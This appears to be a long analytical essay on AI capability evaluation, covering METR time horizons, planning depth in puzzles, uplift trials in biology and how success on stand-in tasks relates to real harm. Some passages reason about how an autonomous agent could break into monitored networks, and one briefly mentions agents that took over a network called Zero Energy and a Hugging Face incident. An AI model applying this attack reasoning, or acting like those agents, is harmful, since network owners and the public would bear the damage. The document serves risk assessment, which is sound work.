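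A small improvement can greatly lengthen a model's time horizon where the success curve is flat. Suppose each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.1 on the flat part of the curve, from 3 to 30 minutes, and by 0.6 elsewhere. A model with a 3-minute horizon succeeds on half of 3-minute tasks, and raising that rate to 58% extends its horizon to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours requires raising the success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%.

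Current models are far past the flat stretch, so the finding mainly changes how we should interpret the progress of earlier ones. It could also matter for future models, because the longest of the 228 tasks takes a person about 30 hours and nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond that. If the curve is flat again somewhere, a modest improvement could raise the measured horizon from a week to several months, whereas a large improvement might barely raise it where the curve is steep. Lewis raised the same problem for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

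Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's graph. When they plotted their own estimates of each model's ability (the α in the formula), rescaled to fit METR's axis, the points nearly matched METR's. The graph may therefore be a good record of ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

Time horizons are useful only if the time a task takes humans predicts how hard it is for models. It does so well for METR's software tasks, but much less well elsewhere. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was only weakly related to whether models succeeded. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that models did no worse on the more expensive jobs, though these presumably take longer. Even where the method works, horizons can vary greatly between domains. By METR's figures, they are about as long in mathematics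 as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen. A horizon measured on programming therefore can't be applied to laboratory work or fraud.

### The dispute over messy tasks

METR's tasks are also neater than most real work. Each comes with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and a program can usually grade the result. In a messier task, the goal may be vague, other people may have to agree, a mistake may be impossible to undo, or it may take weeks to learn whether the work was good.

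In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Witkin writes that people share the graph as evidence that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. Witkin objects that success on the graph's tidy tasks can't support conclusions about much messier work.

METR accepts much of this. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when people judged the result as a whole than when automatic tests graded it. Code can pass every test and still be code no colleague would accept. The January list adds that developers can train for any gradable task, so METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks to avoid overestimating real performance.

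METR's task times are for skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code might need a fraction of the time, so an eight-hour horizon means eight hours of work for a skilled newcomer.

METR's main defence is that models improved at a similar rate on messier and neater tasks in the original study. If that holds generally, messiness delays progress rather than permanently blocking it. Suppose the horizon on messy work is a tenth of the horizon on neat work, and both double every seven months. A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so messy work would be about 23 months behind.

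That inference is reasonable within the range METR tested, but the range is narrow. METR could include a task only if it could define success and grade it, so even the messier tasks were fairly neat. The real disagreement between Witkin and METR is over whether the same growth rate applies to work that nobody can grade automatically, and comparing one set of gradable tasks with another can't settle it.

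### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to address both the shortage of long tasks and the complaint that the tasks were too neat in its next study. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks like those AI researchers face. They focused on AI research because a model that could do it well might speed up the development of its successors.

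On tasks that a program can grade, time horizons kept growing, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first graph had shown them doubling roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At the seven-month rate, horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the 3.6-month rate.

The models did less well when the work needed judgement and gave them little feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

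A likely reason is the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer at once. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

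The evaluation task is informative because designing a good test requires anticipating many of the problems that can spoil a score, such as an unintended shortcut or a grader that rejects correct answers. But a score of zero on one task, as judged by one organisation's staff, doesn't show how far the models are from succeeding, because a nearly useful design would have counted the same as nonsense. Sayash Kapoor, who led the experiment with the iPhone app, welcomed the more creative tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but thought much more work was needed.

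The update shows that models are worse at tasks requiring judgement, as expected. This doesn't refute METR's earlier finding that progress was similar on messy and neat tasks. To find out whether models are also improving more slowly at tasks requiring judgement, METR will have to give the same tasks to later models.

### Horizons on companies' own work

AI companies' internal figures allow a comparison with real work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* measured how unevenly the company's agents perform.

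*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's graph. METR had no reliable horizons for the newest models, so Naam used estimates based on the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the best model available on September 1, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

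Those two ratios are partly the result of comparing different models. When Naam compared each company's internal figure with the estimate for the same model, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. They are still very high, but the larger number in each comparison comes from extending METR's curve into a range where METR doesn't trust its own measurements.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of an 80% success threshold. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes. If the chance of failure per minute of task length were constant, a 50% horizon of two hours would imply an 80% horizon of 39 minutes. So the agents must fail at many short tasks for reasons other than length, which fits the large difference between checking training runs and writing inference code.

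Tasks that nobody could complete would have the same effect. In real work, an experiment may depend on data that doesn't exist, or a request may be too vague to carry out. This is one of the objections Naam replies to. The model in the earlier example had a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall to 24 minutes, while its 50% horizon would fall only to 6.6 hours. A short 80% horizon can therefore be due as much to impossible tasks as to the model's limitations.

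A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the project. METR counts the hours a newcomer would need. On a company's internal projects, the natural comparison is a researcher who already knows the code and may need 20 minutes for something that would take a newcomer two hours. Measured that way, the same work would count as one-sixth as long. The agent lacks that researcher's knowledge, so it has more to find out than the task's length suggests. Colleagues also judge the result by whether they can use it, which is a stricter standard than passing a test.

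Other evidence also suggests that high scores overstate how useful models are at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish, although parts of it are becoming automated. No comparable figures exist for Anthropic, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

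Whether the gap is constant matters more. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, METR's graph is a poor guide to when models will be able to do such work. But four months at one company is very little data, and researchers who see agents improve may start giving them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

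A 12-minute horizon on internal research is a poor reason to worry less about dangerous capabilities, because it describes what an agent does reliably on work that is often vague and hard to check. Breaking into a network is closer to METR's well-defined tasks, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed on Zero Energy.

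## How far ahead a model plans

An attack on a network can take many hours without requiring much foresight. Trying a stolen password on 500 machines takes a long time, but no attempt depends on another. Planning depth, or how many dependent steps ahead a system looks, matters when an early choice decides whether a much later step will work. For example, an intruder may need a stolen administrator password for the sixth step of an attack but have to avoid using it in the first five, because logging in would prompt the staff to change it.

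Multi-stage attacks often involve choices like this, as does pursuing a goal despite obstacles. When defenders block one route, an attacker has to work out which remaining routes still lead to the target, and a wrong guess may close another. A system that plans only one step ahead will do this badly, even if it carries out each step perfectly.

### Equal averages, different depths

Suppose a test has equally many tasks at each depth from 1 to 10. Three very different systems could all score 50% on it. System A solves every task up to depth 5 and none deeper. System B solves half the tasks at every depth. System C gets each step right 86.9% of the time and never recovers from a mistake.

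| Depth | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 87% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 (not tested) | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| 20, at least one success in ten attempts | 0% | 99.9% | 46% |

The last two rows assume that each pattern continues beyond the tested depths, and the last row also assumes independent attempts. If an attack requires a depth of 20, A is harmless and B is very dangerous. But on a test that stopped at depth 5, A would score 100% and look twice as capable as B.

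Testers can avoid this mistake by reporting a success-by-depth curve, which shows the success rate at each depth. The curve's shape can also help explain why a system fails. B's flat curve suggests that something other than depth causes its failures, perhaps a file format it can't handle that appears in half the tasks. If so, B would always fail the same half, and retrying wouldn't help.

Planning depth is hard to control directly, so researchers usually vary the length of the shortest solution instead. Much of the dispute over whether language models can plan comes from treating planning depth and solution length as the same thing.

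### Blocksworld and its disguised version

In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack. This requires some foresight, because a block placed too early may bury one needed later. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) compares the problem to standing where several paths meet. The first choice is the hardest, because the solver has to trace the right path back from a distant goal.

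*PlanBench* (2022) turned Blocksworld into a test for language models, and GPT-4 failed most parts of it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ordinary language models with OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. On 600 problems that involve three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps, the best ordinary model solved 62.6% and o1-preview solved 97.8%.

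The researchers then gave o1-preview 110 larger problems, which take 20 to 40 steps. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly ones that take fewer than 28 steps. Pooling all 710 problems would have given o1-preview a score of 86% and hidden how steeply its success fell as the problems got longer. Part of that drop may not reflect its planning ability, because the early version of o1-preview seemed to have a cap on how much it could reason about each problem.

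The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same 600 problems with misleading names for the actions and relations. The required depth is the same, but no ordinary model reached 5%, and o1-preview fell to 52.8%, then to 37.3% when the names were random strings. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program unaffected by names, solved every problem in about a quarter of a second. A model's success at a given depth therefore depended heavily on how familiar the problem looked, so a curve measured on familiar problems would have overestimated its planning on unfamiliar ones.

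### Apple's puzzles and the point of collapse

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple study, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles were Blocksworld, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there.

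Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

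*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blames the test for the models' failures. At about ten tokens a move, a full answer for the 13-disk Tower of Hanoi would use most or all of the output limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, but the grader still marked models as failing those puzzles. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models had very high accuracy, though in only a few trials.

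Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers, but kept their conclusion. They replied that the output limit can't explain the collapse because the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with ten. They also objected to accepting programs as answers, because the standard solution is probably in the training data.

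They are right about the output limit. But early mistakes are also what we would expect from a model that knows the method and occasionally slips. If it slips on 1% of moves, its first mistake will come at around move 100 on average, whatever the size of the tower. Even a lower error rate makes success fall steeply, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. This is what happens to a model that gets 99.5% of moves right and can't recover:

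| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

So a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi doesn't necessarily mean that the model has reached the limit of how far ahead it can plan. The puzzle barely tests planning anyway, because a simple rule determines each move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) split a version with more than a million moves into single moves and had language models vote on each one. This solved the puzzle without a mistake, even though no model call had to consider more than one move.

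River Crossing is stronger evidence of a planning limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but in River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it usually broke a rule by about the fourth move. Occasional slips can't explain such early failures on a shorter puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few such crossings in training, in which case the failures would be partly due to the puzzle's unfamiliarity.

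### Planning and carrying out a plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated planning from execution by supplying the plan. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word after another and asked for the running total of their numbers. Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, was making mistakes in more than half its attempts.

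The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes of their own. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn before its chance of a perfect result fell below 50%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

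Which ability a model lacks matters when assessing danger. A model that plans well but makes mistakes carrying out its plans could become dangerous as soon as someone adds a program that checks each step. A different kind of help is needed if the model can't work out which first step leads to the goal.

### Results for newer models

For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new tasks in eight planning domains. The tasks were far harder than those in PlanBench, and some of the Blocksworld ones had hundreds of blocks. A program checked every plan, the models had no tools, and conventional planners got half an hour for each task. They also ran a disguised version of the tasks, with random strings in place of names.

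| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks under the disguise, which had sharply lowered the scores of earlier models. In its reasoning, it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. But it solved only seven fewer tasks in the four domains it never recognised, so familiarity can't account for most of its success.

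Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729. These lengths overstate how far ahead the models planned. The longest plan was for a lift, which can deliver its passengers one after another. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which works for any number of blocks and needs hardly any foresight.

Sokoban is more demanding. The player pushes boxes through a maze and can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 22. Both models solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, which has repetitive action patterns. A pooled score of 245 out of 360 doesn't show this difference.

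Performance still collapses, but at different sizes for different puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. The researchers did not raise the token budget for harder levels, so some models may have failed because they ran out of tokens. They interpret abrupt collapse as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but their formula for accumulated errors also predicts a sharp drop.

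How an agent chooses its actions also changes the curve. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gave agents complete information about a simplified environment and grouped questions by how many steps ahead the agent had to look. As that number rose, accuracy fell quickly for agents that picked whatever looked best at each step, and more slowly for agents that examined what would follow. A curve measured with one scaffold may therefore not hold with another.

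Newer models have also overcome some of these limits. In mid-2025, Claude Sonnet 4 could finish only the introductory level of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that, about a year later, two models had solved the game.

### Look-ahead inside networks

A plot of success rate against depth can't show whether a system looked ahead or followed a rule of thumb that happened to work. Researchers have tried to find out by examining activity inside neural networks.

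*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move directly from the board, without searching through continuations. A probe, which is a simple statistical model trained to read information out of a network's activity, predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Because a network can contain information it doesn't use, the researchers also replaced the activity on individual squares with activity from another position. Replacing it on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.

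The setting was narrow because the researchers had selected puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to solve without looking ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that other habits learned in training can override look-ahead, so the network may work out a good continuation but play a different move.

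The longest plans come from a small network trained to play Sokoban. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity, and showed that this activity helps cause those actions. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out part of how it plans. The network stores the direction in which it will push a box at each location. These directions form paths, which it extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals until they connect.

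The best-known evidence that language models plan ahead comes from rhyme. In 2025, Anthropic examined how Claude completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". The Decoder reports that Claude picked the rhyming word first and then wrote towards it, although the researchers had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought. When they altered the chosen word, the text leading up to it changed too. *What's the plan?* (2026) used a simpler technique to make this kind of intervention on many models. Changing a model's internal activity at the end of the first line changed both the rhyme and the words before it, even in fairly small models. This is real planning, but over a short span, since the second line of Claude's couplet has only seven words.

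### What the inner evidence adds to the curve

These experiments refute the claim that a network trained only to produce the next move or word can't look ahead, but they help very little in predicting whether a model is dangerous. Giving a model ten-step tasks reveals more about whether it can handle a ten-step dependency than finding that it plans a line of verse. The chess result also shows that a network can look ahead internally without this appearing in its behaviour. Reasoning models do much of their planning in text before they act, which none of these experiments examined.

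Evidence from inside a model would be more useful beyond the tested depths, where it could show whether the patterns of A and B continue. Of the cases here, only the Sokoban work partly did this. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used what they had learned about the network to make it work on much larger puzzles than those in its training. Ordinary tests of the unmodified network would have underestimated what somebody who understood it could get it to do. But that network was small and played only one game, and nobody has published a comparable account of how a leading language model plans an attack.

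For now, testers should rely on the curve and extend it to greater depths where they can. One curve may not be enough, because *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds evidence that two distinct abilities underlie models' answers to eight kinds of planning questions.

### Trial and error in place of planning

An agent doesn't have to foresee that an approach will fail if it can try it and then back out. With enough attempts and good tools, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead might do as much damage as one that plans many steps ahead.

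How well trial and error works depends on how soon the agent learns that it has made a wrong choice. Suppose an attack requires ten choices in a row, each with three options, of which only one is right. The agent tries options in random order without repeating any, and each wrong try has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm.

| When the agent learns of a mistake | Most tries it could need | Chance of finishing without an alarm |
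|---|---|---|
| After each choice | 30 single choices | about 60% |
| After every five choices | 486 sequences of five | under 1% |
| Only at the end | 59,049 sequences of ten | about 0.03% |

With immediate feedback, an agent with no foresight has a good chance of succeeding. With delayed feedback, it could still succeed on a network where nobody responds to alarms, since a computer can make 59,049 attempts if each takes little time and compute. On a monitored network, it would almost certainly get caught, so the attacker would need an agent that can rule out most of the wrong sequences before trying them.

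Hacking often gives quick feedback, and the models that took over Zero Energy faced no active defenders, so we can't tell from their perfect record how much they depended on planning.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that when models wrote a complete plan before acting, the best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted step by step and a single impossible action ended the run, none solved more than 40%. The second condition was no harder in principle, because the agents could have looked up the whole task, planned it and then carried out the plan. Instead, they mostly acted without checking the current state first. The study used only 50 tasks, and its four models included the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do much better.

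How far ahead an agent plans may make no difference when mistakes have minor consequences. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that chose one step at a time with agents that planned everything first and revised the plan only when necessary. On well-defined questions that required looking up data, neither approach was consistently more accurate, even when the questions needed more steps.

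Tools can also do the planning for a model. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that testers should treat planning as a property of the whole system, including its software and tools. It describes a system in which a language model translates a problem into formal language and a conventional planner solves it. An attacker could do the same with a planner such as Fast Downward. But the planner needs an accurate description of the possible actions and their effects, and an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to discover most of that by exploring.

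Testers could measure how far trial and error replaces planning by building ten versions of one cyber range, all with the same number of steps. In each version, a tempting early action would block a later step, and the number of steps between them would vary from one to ten. Testers would run every version with the alarms on and off, and give the agent the tools an attacker would have. If success falls with distance only when the alarms are on, the agent has been relying on retries rather than planning. With 30 runs per version at each alarm setting, the test would take 600 runs, and a success rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 69%.

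## From success on test tasks to harm in the world

Testers can't let people try to make a biological weapon to see whether a model would help them. Instead, they use harmless stand-in tasks that resemble part of a dangerous activity, such as answering virology questions or attacking a simulated network. Even if testers measure the success rate on a stand-in perfectly, they can use it to judge danger only if they also know how the stand-in relates to the real activity.

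### When failing a stand-in rules out a danger

To rule out a danger because a model failed a test task, testers have to assume that any model capable of the dangerous act would also pass the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list this among the assumptions they think developers should have to state and defend. Suppose testers conclude that a model can't break into a company because it can't find flaws in the company's software. That conclusion follows only if every way in requires finding such a flaw. If the model could phone an employee and persuade them to reveal a password, its failure to find flaws would be weak evidence that it can't break in.

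The assumption may hold for most models but not all. Suppose we initially think a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that 10% of harmless models would pass the stand-in. If 95% of dangerous models would pass, a failure lowers the model's chance of being dangerous to about 1.4%. If only 70% would pass, because the rest could use another route, a failure lowers it only to about 8%. More runs of the same stand-in wouldn't close this gap, since a model that relies on the other route would keep failing.

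Barnett and Thiergart think testers could justify the assumption for misuse by people, though with difficulty. The testers would have to understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do, which takes expert knowledge. They can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by training it further, while attackers have only the monitored public version. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. Testers can also outdo an amateur much more easily than a government.

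Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could justify ruling out harm from an AI system acting on its own because it fails a stand-in task. The system might find a route that no person would think of and that doesn't require the skill being tested. It might also use abilities that the testers failed to draw out. With misuse, testers need to worry only about what people can get a model to do, but an autonomous system wouldn't depend on anyone's skill at prompting it.

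The Hugging Face incident shows that other routes to harm are a practical problem. Many of the agents involved had been assigned tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, so scores on those tasks gave no warning of what the agents could do.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that tests can establish only a lower limit on a model's capabilities. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several. A single test can therefore badly underestimate a model, but failures can still be informative. If skilled testers work hard to get a model to do something and fail, an amateur with the same model and fewer resources will probably fail too.

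### Retries and steps that can't be repeated

Even if the test task is a good stand-in for the real one, how high a success rate is dangerous depends on the threat. If an attacker can retry easily and see at once what worked, a 2% success rate gives about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If an attack has ten steps that the attacker can't repeat, even 90% reliability at each step gives only about a 35% chance of completing it.

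| Success rate per attempt or step | At least one success in 100 attempts | Ten unrepeatable steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | about 0% |
| 2% | 87% | about 0% |
| 50% | about 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | about 100% | 35% |
| 99% | about 100% | 90% |

When failed attempts are easy to repeat, nearly all the increase in danger comes before the success rate reaches 5%, when many people would still call the model incapable. But nearly all the increase comes after the success rate passes 70% when causing harm takes ten steps that can't be retried.

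Many attacks combine steps that can be retried with steps that can't. An intruder might practise on a private copy of some software until an exploit works, then use it on a real network where a mistake would raise the alarm. If each practice attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of finding a working exploit. If the attack then requires three steps that can't be retried, each with a 90% chance of success, the overall chance is 63%.

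The 87% figure also holds only if the attacker can recognize a success. Suppose a model writes 100 different laboratory procedures, two of which would work. If checking each one took a second, the attacker could check them all in under two minutes. If each check took two weeks of laboratory work, checking them all would take almost four years, and an attacker with time to try only one would have a 2% chance of picking one that works. Hacking is usually closer to the first case and biology to the second.

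*BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models modify laboratory procedures, shows that retries can change which model looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 did about equally well with one attempt, but Kimi K3 was clearly ahead when the researchers counted only the best of ten. It gained 31.5% of the credit it had missed at first, compared with 19.6–22.5% for the GPT-5.6 models, whose answers varied less. The researchers treat the best of ten as an upper limit because a scientist would have to pick out the best answer without seeing the grades.

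### Equal steps in score

Lewis suggests that for an autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of reliability matters, because anything less reliable is useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could be transformative, though a higher one would be better still. So a ten-point rise in a score could be a huge change in capability or almost none, depending on where on the scale it happens and what the capability is for.

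Time horizons have the same problem. METR's estimate rose from under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If each extra hour represented the same amount of capability, that one release would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress, which is hard to believe. Testers can partly avoid the problem by working out what a score implies for a particular threat, as in the table, instead of treating the score as a measure of danger.

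### A laboratory trial with novices

All these calculations treat the model as the attacker. In biology, a person still has to do much of the work by hand, so researchers also measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it.

By early 2025, models were doing very well on written biology tests. An organiser of the laboratory trial that followed recalls in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a novice could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

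*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. Active Site, a research group, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

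The participants got a laboratory, a list of supplies and a goal for each task, but no procedures and no help from staff. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

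| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

The main result was therefore no statistically significant difference between the groups, and one more success in the model group would have made the two rates almost equal. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The closest to significance was in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner.

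After seeing how few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined the evidence from all the tasks. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with about an 86% probability that the models helped. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered people's chances somewhat or more than doubled them. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of these the completion rate was higher in the group with models than in the group without.

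The trial is weak evidence against a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is much better evidence against a very large benefit, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

### Why the test scores and the laboratory results differed

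*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study done entirely on computers, found much more uplift. Novices took written biology tests with and without access to models. Access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a virology test, their average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but models working alone often did better than novices using them. So novices often failed to get the models' full performance even on written questions, with no lab work involved.

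Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write biology test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not have been enough.

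*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, found that the trial's result had a cause other than "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Commentators often attribute the result to tacit knowledge, which would mean that a better model would help novices little. The reanalysis examined the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces on a computer before assembling them in the laboratory.

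The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had a plan that could have worked. In their last attempt, 27 others had used wrong pieces and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29, 12 finished the task, or 41%. The original analysis had compared those 12 with the 56 people who seemed to have chosen correctly, and the resulting 21% looked like a failure of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones.

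The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right plan, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis shows that bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts, so they expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

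*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the participants without models grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult for novices. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

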